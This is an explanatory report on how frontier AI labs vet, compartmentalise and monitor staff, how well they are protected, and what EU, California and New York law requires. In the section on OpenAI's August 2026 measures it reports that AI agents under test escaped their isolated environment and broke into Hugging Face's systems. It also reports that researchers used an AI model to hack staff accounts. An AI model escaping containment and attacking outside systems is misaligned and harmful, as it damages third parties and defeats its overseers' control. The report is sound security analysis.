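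A lab that rents space in a data centre can depend less on the landlord by leasing a whole room, hiring its own guards, and installing locks and cameras that the landlord doesn't control. It can also put its own seals on the servers and keep the keys that decrypt the weights at another site. If it discovers a break-in, it can withhold those keys the next time the machines start, although this won't protect weights already in use.

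Under the SL5 standard, a landlord's technician would need a continuous escort from the lab's most trusted tier of staff. If a site needed 20 half-hour repairs a day, a single escort would spend ten hours watching technicians. The lab could reduce that burden by training its own staff to do the repairs, but those staff would then have the best opportunity to tamper with the machines.

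## How are staff vetted, limited and monitored?

An escort protects a server room only if the lab can trust the escort. Background checks give the lab some reason to trust an employee, but someone can pass every check and turn disloyal a year later. A lab therefore also limits what each person can do alone and watches for misuse. These controls mostly affect loyal employees, because nearly all employees are loyal.

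### The five sensitivity levels

The SL5 standard sorts a lab's jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by how close they bring someone to protected models and critical systems. SenL-1 means ordinary company access. SenL-5 is for custodians, the people who have direct responsibility for the weights. The standard leaves the exact boundaries in between to a separate Task Force document, *The Sensitivity Levels Framework* (2025). Higher levels add duties to those below:

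| Level | Background checks | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Disclosure form, plus interviews with the employee and referees | Giving notice of travel; accepting dual authorisation |
| SenL-5 | Same as SenL-4 | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the lab |

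The disclosure form is a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The SF-86 covers past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign travel, debts and criminal records. Government investigators can check the answers against intelligence files. A lab is less likely to catch a lie about a foreign contact because it can use only sources lawfully open to private companies.

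Thiergart and colleagues say their scheme is as close to government clearances as a private organization can feasibly get, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. A lab can't apply for real clearances on its own. RAND explains that a US agency has to sponsor each applicant, and that the job has to require access to classified information.

The lab screens SenL-1 staff again every 18 months and SenL-5 staff every 13. A move to a higher level or a warning sign also triggers a new check. After a change in an employee's circumstances, the next scheduled check comes an average of nine months later at SenL-1 and six and a half months later at SenL-5. This difference is small, so most of the extra protection at SenL-5 has to come from closer monitoring between checks.

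Even on the slower schedule, a lab with 5,000 employees would have to rescreen about 13 people every working day, as well as screening new recruits. If it lets recruits start before their checks are complete, the standard requires extra controls on them in the meantime.

Labs also need a sensible rule for which foreign contacts staff must report. An engineer with parents in Shanghai has foreign contacts every week. If she has to report each phone call, the security team will get more reports than it can review, and she may stop reporting. A lab would learn more by having her report new contacts, and old ones who start asking about her work.

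### Limiting what one person can reach

Compartmentalisation limits each secret to the people who need it. It helps even when vetting fails, because a disloyal employee can steal only what he can reach. It also makes leaks easier to trace, because there are fewer suspects. If only 12 employees could read a stolen training recipe, rather than 2,000, investigators could interview them all in a few days.

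OpenAI stored most of its code in one shared repository. Five people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The report, carried by The Indian Express as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, says the repository was dense enough to deter some attackers in the past, but AI agents can now sift through that much material. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

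Compartmentalisation makes it harder for researchers to share ideas. A team that can't see another team's failed experiments may repeat them, and nobody outside a project can point out its mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture for this reason, and because it attracts staff. Compartmentalisation also does little to reduce the risk from executives, system administrators and custodians, whose jobs require wide access.

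### Requiring a second person

Two-person integrity means nobody is ever alone with a protected asset. Under the SL5 standard, only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. If a technician tried to fit an interposer to a server, the other person might see it.

Under dual authorisation, the system does not carry out certain commands, such as copying the weights, until two people approve them. The two need not be in the same room, but for any operation on the weights at least one must be a SenL-5 custodian. The lab can enforce dual authorisation by splitting a cryptographic key between the two people, so that neither can decrypt anything alone.

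Both rules reduce the damage from a vetting mistake. Suppose one in every 100 custodians who pass vetting is disloyal. If the lab pairs custodians at random and their loyalties are independent, about one pair in 10,000 will consist of two disloyal people. A disloyal custodian with an honest partner must deceive that partner or try to recruit them, and the partner may report a failed recruitment attempt to security.

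Two-person rules are expensive. Keeping one person in a room around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week, and keeping two there takes at least nine, without allowing for holidays and illness. Dual authorisation can also be dangerous in an emergency, when someone may have to act before a second person answers the phone.

#### Two custodians recruited together

The figure of one pair in 10,000 is far too low if disloyal people find each other. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who spied for the Soviet Union from the late 1960s until 1985, recruited a friend who also had access to secret codes, and later his brother and his son. An intelligence service that knows about the two-person rule may look for a married couple or two old friends to recruit.

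Suppose a lab has 20 custodians and two of them work for the same spy. If custodians choose their own partners, the two could be on duty together tomorrow. If a computer picks one of the 190 possible pairs at random each day, they would wait 190 days on average to be paired. Random pairing therefore delays collusion but doesn't prevent it. Requiring three people for the most sensitive operations would stop these two. RAND's SL4 measures are already based on the assumption that two people may act together.

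The rule also depends on the vetting it is supposed to back up. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy* states that poor personnel security jeopardises control by several people. The policy comes from the operator of the internet's root key, which computers use to check that website addresses are genuine.

#### Approval out of habit

A loyal approver can also let a theft through. If she handles 40 requests a day, 250 days a year, she sees 10,000 a year. If one in 10,000 is malicious, she has to catch about one bad request a year, and by the second month she may be approving requests without checking them carefully.

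The lab can send the approver fewer requests by requiring dual authorisation only for important actions. It can also test her with fake requests that she ought to reject. She should not work for the person whose requests she approves, since it is hard to refuse someone who decides her bonus.

### Monitoring and false alarms

At SenL-1 and SenL-2, monitoring consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits. At SenL-5, the lab closely watches what custodians do on its most restricted systems. Monitoring can catch changes that hiring checks cannot. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal (in an article republished by Mint) that the traditional approach is to verify someone's identity and then trust what they do, which can miss a threat that develops over time.

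Because disloyal employees are rare, even a monitoring system that sounds very accurate can flag mostly loyal ones. In a hypothetical lab of 5,000 people, five are disloyal. A system that catches 90 percent of disloyal employees and wrongly flags 1 percent of loyal ones would flag, on average, 4.5 disloyal employees and about 50 of the 4,995 loyal ones. Only about 8 percent of the people it flagged would be disloyal.

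| System | Disloyal staff flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Share of those flagged who are disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 4.5 | 50 | 8% |
| Catches all five | 5 | 50 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags only 0.1 percent | 4.5 | 5 | 47% |
| As described, plus an independent second check | 4.05 | 5 | 45% |

The second check in the table catches 90 percent of the disloyal people it examines and wrongly flags 10 percent of the loyal ones. It is less accurate than the first system, but it examines only 54 or 55 people instead of 5,000. Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last disloyal employee.

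Real figures could be much worse. If the system makes new mistakes every month, it will wrongly flag people about 600 times a year. A lab also can't easily measure its catch rate, because it doesn't know how many disloyal employees it has. Monitoring 100 custodians instead of 5,000 employees would produce about one false alarm per round of checks, which is a good reason to reserve the closest monitoring for the top level.

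Combining unrelated signs can also cut false alarms. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, the accused OpenAI engineer, used an internal AI tool to find out which company officials were most likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. He was also allegedly seen about a dozen times near a room he had no authority to enter. An employee might have a good reason to make such queries, and might also walk past an executive meeting room, but the queries and sightings together would have justified a closer look.

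### After an alert

An alert alone doesn't justify punishment, but it should start an inquiry. The security team should first preserve the relevant records, then look for ordinary explanations, such as a new project or a software fault. Someone who doesn't know about the alert can check separate evidence, such as badge records or copied files. If the risk is serious, the lab can suspend access to the material involved without accusing anyone.

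If the invented lab gave a two-week suspension to everyone its system flagged, it would lose about 100 weeks of work from loyal employees. But waiting can be worse, as Google found when it left Linwei Ding's access in place for three weeks after its first alert. A narrow suspension during a quick search of his upload history would have done little harm if he had been innocent.

The standard assigns these decisions to a team from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department. The team should hear the employee's side before the lab disciplines them. It might delay that conversation if the employee could destroy evidence, but should not skip it.

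OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher, in autumn 2026. She wrote that the company's stated reason was her access to an executive's email, according to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*. She says she had the access for recruiting work and asked the IT department to remove it when she finished. She says she then accidentally opened a confidential message in a phone app and told the executive soon afterwards. If her account is right, the access log would look much the same as if a spy had opened the message. OpenAI says its investigation found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what she and two dismissed colleagues had described, but it has not published the evidence.

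### Do these programmes work?

The evidence is thin, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, who have collected insider cases since 2001, found that many people who stole intellectual property did so in the weeks around their departure. A lab can therefore review the recent downloads of anyone who resigns, though in Ding's case a review of his last month would have missed most of the theft.

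According to NIST guidance reproduced in a standard by Thiergart and colleagues, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with co-workers often precede some insider crimes. These signs can help investigators decide where to look, but many disgruntled people never steal anything. Research on known cases also can't be used to measure how many thefts a programme prevents.

NPSA, the British government's protective security agency, used a study of insider cases and other research to identify seven elements of good personnel security. Screening before employment is only one of them; others include monitoring, investigation and a workplace culture in which people take security seriously. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), another British government framework, lists nearly the same elements. This suggests that officials agree on what good practice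 is, but it isn't independent proof that the practice works.

Government vetting has failed in well-known cases. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow. Edward Snowden had a top-secret clearance when he copied National Security Agency files in 2013. Jack Teixeira's supervisors in the Air National Guard warned him about looking at intelligence unrelated to his job, but he kept his access until classified documents had spread online. These cases show that vetting isn't reliable enough to use alone, but not how often it fails, because several million Americans hold clearances and nobody knows how many spies vetting has rejected or deterred.

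Polygraph screening has the same base-rate problem as the invented lab. In the best-known analysis, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of them would also wrongly flag about 1,600 loyal employees. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs on staff.

### Employing foreign nationals

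Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals at technology companies a national security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire urged the industry to focus on hiring US citizens, according to Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores sobre la contratación* (2026). The former researcher Jacob Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring limits like those in aerospace, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

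The strongest reason for concern about foreign staff is that their governments can pressure them, partly through relatives at home. This argument doesn't assume that foreigners are less honest.

The labs reply that they can't do without foreign researchers. Infobae reports that in April 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, called foreign recruits a "national strategic asset" and asked for a faster path to citizenship for them. She said only half of the world's 300 leading AI researchers were American. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. That group includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied overseas, so a ban on foreign nationals would affect fewer than 70 percent. A ban could still ruin a research team,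 and China would be keen to hire the people it excluded.

Government officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, according to reporting by The Information that Just Security cites, but the industry objected and a June executive order did not include the ban. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to screen its users by nationality, so it suspended access for all users, and its own foreign employees lost access too. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

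#### What a ban would achieve

Suppose that 1,500 of the invented lab's 5,000 employees are foreign nationals, including three of its five disloyal employees. A foreign national there is about three and a half times as likely to be disloyal as a citizen. Even so, a ban on foreign nationals would remove 1,497 loyal people along with the three disloyal ones, and would leave the other two disloyal employees in place.

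Those two matter because citizens also steal secrets. Ahmad Abouammo, from the Twitter case, and Xiaoqing Zheng, the turbine engineer, were US citizens. So were Ames, Snowden and Teixeira. A citizens-only rule would have kept out Alfozan, a permanent resident who has pleaded not guilty, but it would also have kept out many people nobody accuses of anything.

#### What the law allows

US law generally forbids employers from discriminating by national origin. It also bars most of them from favoring citizens over refugees and many permanent residents, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people granted asylum from applying by wrongly claiming that export rules barred it from hiring them. The department dropped the case in 2025.

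Export rules restrict some jobs. If a lab shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in San Francisco, US law treats this as an export to that person's country. The lab may need a licence, and must keep the employee away from the controlled work until it has one. Nationals of some partner countries are exempt in certain cases, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exemption, and US policy is to refuse licences to share military technical data with them.

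Just Security favours checks based on an employee's conduct and access. One model is the US arms-export rules, which allow certain transfers to foreign employees if the company screens for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties. A lab could largely limit checks on most employees to their status and government lists, and reserve deeper reviews for those who test unreleased models or can move weights. It could ask citizens the same questions, which might reveal an undisclosed payment from a foreign official.

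This is fairer than a ban, but employees born abroad will still face more questions because they have more relatives and trips there. Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening by June 2024, and PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns* mentions worries about growing xenophobia in the industry. Suspicion can also weaken security, because an employee who expects to lose her job for having a Chinese passport is less likely to report that someone from the consulate has been asking about her work.

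### Privacy

Labs collect much personal information when they vet and monitor staff, and state laws limit how they collect and use it. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois as an unresolved problem. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character must disclose the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Illinois requires written consent before a company collects fingerprints or face scans, which an access system for a Red Zone might use.

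The California rule creates a conflict between security and fairness to applicants. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that "a counterintelligence assessment is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." A spy who read the report would learn what the lab knew, but an innocent applicant who never saw it couldn't correct a mistake, such as being confused with someone of the same name. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation. That would protect the government's sources, but the applicant would still need some way to appeal.

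A lab also has to guard its vetting files, which may list employees' debts, relatives and past affairs. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. A lab can reduce the risk by deleting files it no longer needs and storing the rest separately from ordinary personnel records.

### Whistleblowing

Monitoring meant to catch spies can also flag employees who criticise the lab. Someone who has raised a safety concern without result may well be disgruntled and in conflict with colleagues, which NIST's guidance treats as warning signs. If they send a document to an outside safety group, a monitoring system may be unable to distinguish this from a leak to a competitor.

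OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two other safety researchers, along with Wang. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak wrote that the company's reason was the way he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its AI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their open letter that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

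The fired researchers also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI's research leaders replied that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that the company never dismisses people for doing so. Their full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

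Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly which policies the researchers allegedly broke, or how. The effect on other employees may be the same either way. If they don't know what the policies allow, the cautious ones will stop talking to outside experts altogether, including those the company wants them to talk to.

Federal trade secret law allows an employee to reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, and requires large developers to provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. Neither law gives employees a general right to send confidential files to a non-profit such as METR.

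A lab can settle much of this in advance by telling staff which outside groups they may work with, what they may share and who has to approve it. It should also prevent executives from using the monitoring system to find out who complained about them. To do that, someone outside the executives' chain of command, such as a board committee, should control investigations of employees who have raised concerns.

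## How well protected are the labs now, and what must they do?

Outsiders can check very little about how the labs vet their staff or guard their buildings. Most public information comes from the companies, either as promises in their safety frameworks or as claims that their security is already strong. The independent evidence is mainly estimates, leaks and a few successful hacks. Laws aimed at frontier AI began to require protection for models only in August 2025, and they leave the labs a lot of room to decide what protection is adequate.

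### What the five main labs promise

A safety framework is a company's published policy on the dangers of its models. It typically names capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions each one triggers.

| Lab | Framework | Promise or recommendation on security |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Security controls once a model reaches "High" capability |
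| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy (third version, February 2026) | Protection against most thieves, but not states that target Anthropic or insiders who can reach the weights |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the capability |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | Access for a small team only, and protection against theft, for its riskiest models |
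| xAI | Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Enough security to stop a motivated thief who has no state behind him |

These promises mostly concern weights. A lab could keep all of them and still let a stranger read its whiteboards.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A High model would make existing routes to such harm easier, and a Critical model would open new ones. High capability triggers security controls, but the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capability, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis. That gap became urgent in August 2026, when OpenAI's models were approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks. Abdullahi wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*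 that the real test would be whether the framework's next version made that summer's emergency safeguards permanent.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It serves as the framework that California law requires and as a public summary of the one OpenAI keeps for the EU. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its older framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law.

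The company's other statements make claims about its security but don't commit it to a standard. In a document for governments that want to host its data centres, OpenAI says that it invests in defences against physical intrusion and insider threats, and that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval. Elsewhere it mentions dedicated insider-risk programmes. A job advertisement that ran until May 2026, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, offers a little support for this, since it shows that OpenAI was hiring for such work. An outsider can't learn from any of this how many rooms OpenAI sweeps or how many employees it has vetted.

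#### Anthropic

Anthropic matches its precautions to AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are separate from RAND's Security Levels. It switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The company described more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access to model weights and a limit on the speed of outgoing data.

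The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, corporate spies, politically motivated hackers and state programmes that attack many targets at once. It is not meant to stop states that target Anthropic specifically, or a few groups with similar resources. Eight days before the standard took effect, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude "sophisticated" insiders and insiders working for a state.

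Anthropic's use of the word "sophisticated" is misleading. It covers any insider who has access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access, including technicians and researchers with no special skill. Anthropic's controls may still catch such a person, but its standard doesn't guarantee it, whereas RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand an insider with access to sensitive resources.

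Anthropic left out hostile states on the grounds that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a state with its own weapons laboratories has less need of a chatbot's advice. The reasoning is weaker for other uses of a stolen model, since the same state might want the weights to speed up its own AI research or to run cyberattacks.

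The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions committed the company to hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The new one separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and drops the general promise to pause. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress. The goals include ambitious research into new kinds of security and a central record of development work, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by staff or models.

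Anthropic calls the items in its roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments, so missing one would not break the policy. It also promises a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. A report could reveal a weakness that the roadmap does not address, but Anthropic would decide how much security detail to publish.

#### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Of the five labs' frameworks in the table, only Google DeepMind's uses RAND's scale directly. It recommends SL2 for a model that could give serious help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. The company recommends these levels for the whole field, because guarding one lab's model achieves less if a thief can steal an equally capable one from a rival.

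SL2 is meant to stop a lone professional, which is modest protection for a model that could help with a biological weapon. Google's levels concern only the theft of weights, so they would not have covered the chip and software designs that Linwei Ding took.

Meta promises the tightest protection for a model whose risk it judges critical, but only as far as this is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition allows Meta to limit protection because of cost. Meta has also released the weights of many models for anyone to download, and those no longer need guarding. xAI's security goal excludes state attackers, including the intelligence services that worry RAND most.

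### OpenAI's record since 2025

Far more has become public about security at OpenAI than at its competitors. This may be because reporters follow the company more closely and more of its former employees talk to them, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI is worse protected.

#### The insider-risk team

By June 2025, OpenAI had dismissed some members of the team that works to stop staff from passing secrets to outsiders. OpenAI confirmed the changes to The Information, whose report Zafar relays in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*. The company said it needed to adapt the team to the wider set of threats it faced as it grew. That could mean it replaced people whose skills no longer fitted, or that it had fewer people watching for insider threats for a time. The public accounts don't give the team's size before or after the dismissals.

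#### The July 2025 measures

A few weeks later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened security overall. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions stricter control of sensitive information and more thorough vetting of staff. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats*, OpenAI had also put fingerprint scanners on office doors and moved proprietary technology to offline systems. Other systems needed approval to connect to the outside. The Decoder adds that data centres had stricter entry rules.

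OpenAI called its form of compartmentalisation "information tenting". Only staff admitted to a project could work on it or discuss it. During the development of OpenAI's o1 model, for example, employees had to check that a colleague had been admitted to the project before talking about it in a shared part of the office. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that this frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration.

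These articles all rely on the same Financial Times report, which cites unnamed people close to the company, so they don't independently confirm one another. Only Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, mentions security airlocks, so this detail deserves particular caution. OpenAI didn't answer TechRadar's questions, but it told the Financial Times that no specific breach had prompted the changes.

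The work reportedly sped up after DeepSeek released a rival model, allegedly trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, in January 2025. If that was the motive, the measures only partly fit it. Fingerprint scanners help keep out someone with a borrowed badge or no badge, but they can't prevent distillation, in which a customer on another continent can copy a model through its answers.

These measures protect much less against an employee. OpenAI hired Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of recording its executives, in the month the newspaper reported the stricter vetting. Whether he went through the new checks is not public.

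#### The August 2026 reassignment

OpenAI's next large security effort came after AI agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had paused some training, moved staff to security work and begun to further restrict access to model weights. One person told Reuters that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security that August. It is hard to judge how large a change this was without knowing how many engineers moved and how long they stayed.

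Most of the published measures concern software, such as stronger isolation for risky programs and closer monitoring of the agents. Limits on who can reach the weights would also hinder a human thief. Another new rule expects the staff on duty to pause the activity after a severe alert about a model, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule might also hinder a thief if OpenAI applied it to people.

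#### The November 2026 account

In November 2026, Reuters reported in an article carried by The Indian Express that OpenAI employees had warned about lax security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had taken their concerns to top executives and the board. Some staff came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

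One of the warnings was a 2023 memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI. He argued that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared the memo with some board members after an outsider hacked into OpenAI that year and took details of GPT-4. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, but that means every employee could read those details.

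The former employees also complained that OpenAI kept much of its research documentation on Slack and on GitHub, a website for storing code. Three people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the company did not always check the changes for weaknesses.

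OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, replied that the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. She said its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". The company also says it now reviews its internal tools regularly, has restricted access to sensitive work, and doesn't keep model weights in the large shared code repository that former staff criticised. After Reuters asked for comment, it announced another "internal security sprint".

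Both accounts can be true, because the complaints are mostly about earlier years and OpenAI's reply mostly describes its current practices. Tenting can also protect a few secret projects while the rest of the code stays open to anyone with access to the repository. The former employees may have grievances and OpenAI has a reputation to protect, but the company does not appear to have denied that staff raised these concerns.

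### What outsiders have found

The best-known early inquiry, by Gladstone AI in 2024, is now mainly of historical interest. Gladstone, a company that advises US agencies, spoke to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs while working with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. They also relayed a story about a lab's security official who was not worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's own, but a competent thief would have no reason to reveal the theft.

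Gladstone did not name the lab responsible for each problem, to protect its sources, so outsiders could not check the stories. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. The State Department said Gladstone's assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

#### An estimate of the labs' Security Level

In her talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She said a few advanced labs might have started on some SL4 measures, while others were still much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that the labs do not publish their levels.

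As co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, she talks to people who run security at the labs and knows RAND's scale well. But the Task Force exists to persuade labs to aim higher, which may bias her estimate. She also gave no figures for individual companies, and the estimate is now about a year and a half old and predates OpenAI's July 2025 measures.

If she was right, many labs did not yet have the routines that RAND expects at SL3, such as monthly searches for hidden devices and authorised break-in tests. They could have kept out a lone burglar, but an insider or a well-organised gang might have succeeded.

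#### Hackers as unofficial testers

Two hacks in 2026 provide more recent evidence, though about computer networks rather than buildings. In July, three researchers from the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached internal systems, including the shared code repository. OpenAI thanked them and says it has made similar attacks harder.

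Three researchers got to OpenAI's code, so its protection at the time probably fell short of a standard comparable to SL3, the level on RAND's scale that should stop a team of ten. The comparison isn't exact, because RAND wrote the scale before AI models could do much of a hacker's work and there is no report that the researchers reached any model weights.

In late October, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and entered Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data included some business contact information and basic user account records. If Cathedral's claim is true, an intruder could have learned from those channels much of what a hidden microphone would pick up.

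#### Invited inspectors

OpenAI and Anthropic also advertise SOC 2 reports, for which an outside auditor checks whether a company's security controls worked as described over a set period. These audits exist mainly to reassure customers about their data, and the company helps define what the auditor examines, so a clean report doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tested whether an intruder could follow an employee into the building.

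After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let staff from the non-profit METR and a researcher from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. They studied the agents' behaviour, not physical security, but the visit is still a useful precedent because it shows that a lab can let independent investigators in without giving up control of the building.

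Both companies have since promised more outside scrutiny. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that evaluators such as METR would be able to verify whether the company keeps its safety commitments. If those commitments include the ASL-3 security standard, this would be a stronger check than any the public has now. In October, OpenAI told staff and critics in a statement published by Financial Express that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

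OpenAI made that promise while defending its decision to fire Tomek Korbak and two other safety researchers. Korbak feared that the company would use the firings as a pretext to pull back from METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). OpenAI says that working with independent safety organisations remains core to its safety work.

### What the law requires

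The main laws on frontier AI mention security only briefly, and they differ in how much they ask for inside the building:

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Adequate protection for the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Publish and follow a similar framework |
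| In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general, who can sue | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

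#### The EU

The AI Act requires physical protection for models that pose a "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

The code comes closest to the measures described in earlier sections. A company that signs must say which attackers its security is designed to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It should vet people who could get access to unreleased weights, and keep a register of everywhere it stores them. It should also admit only necessary staff to data centres and other sensitive workplaces, and regularly inspect these sites for unauthorised people and devices. The rule on sensitive workplaces could cover executive meeting rooms as well as server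 halls, depending on how the AI Office interprets "sensitive". A signatory may use other measures if they achieve the same aims.

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from the insiders with the best access to weights, while the code requires protection against insider threats in general. Anthropic could argue that vetting and two-person approval satisfy the code even if they would not stop every such insider. The AI Office would decide whether to accept that argument.

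Signatories also have to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models itself, but the Act does not provide for routine inspections of physical security at the labs' offices.

#### California and New York

SB 53 applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train very large models. Each must describe how it protects unreleased weights against theft or alteration by "internal or external parties", so the law explicitly covers insiders. But it sets no minimum standard, so a company that promised only weak protections would comply as long as it provided them. The company could also remove security details from the description it publishes.

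The duty to report incidents is even narrower. A developer must report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model and used it for research, the developer would not have to report the theft, at least at first, because it would not have killed or injured anyone. The law doesn't require an outside audit, although a framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its risks.

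New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, so the security duty should be much the same. The act mainly adds a specialist office to oversee developers and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days.

### Federal measures

No general federal law requires a private AI lab to guard its weights or vet its staff to a set standard. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule that let companies store the most advanced American weights abroad only under tight security, as Zafar describes. The rule did not cover storage inside the United States, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule.

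The defence authorisation act for 2026 is more directly relevant because it requires the Defense Department to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering risks such as insiders and theft, and to apply them through its contracts. OpenAI signed a $200 million contract with the department in 2025, as Wilkins notes, so the company would have a commercial reason to meet such standards, but a lab that did no defence work could ignore them.

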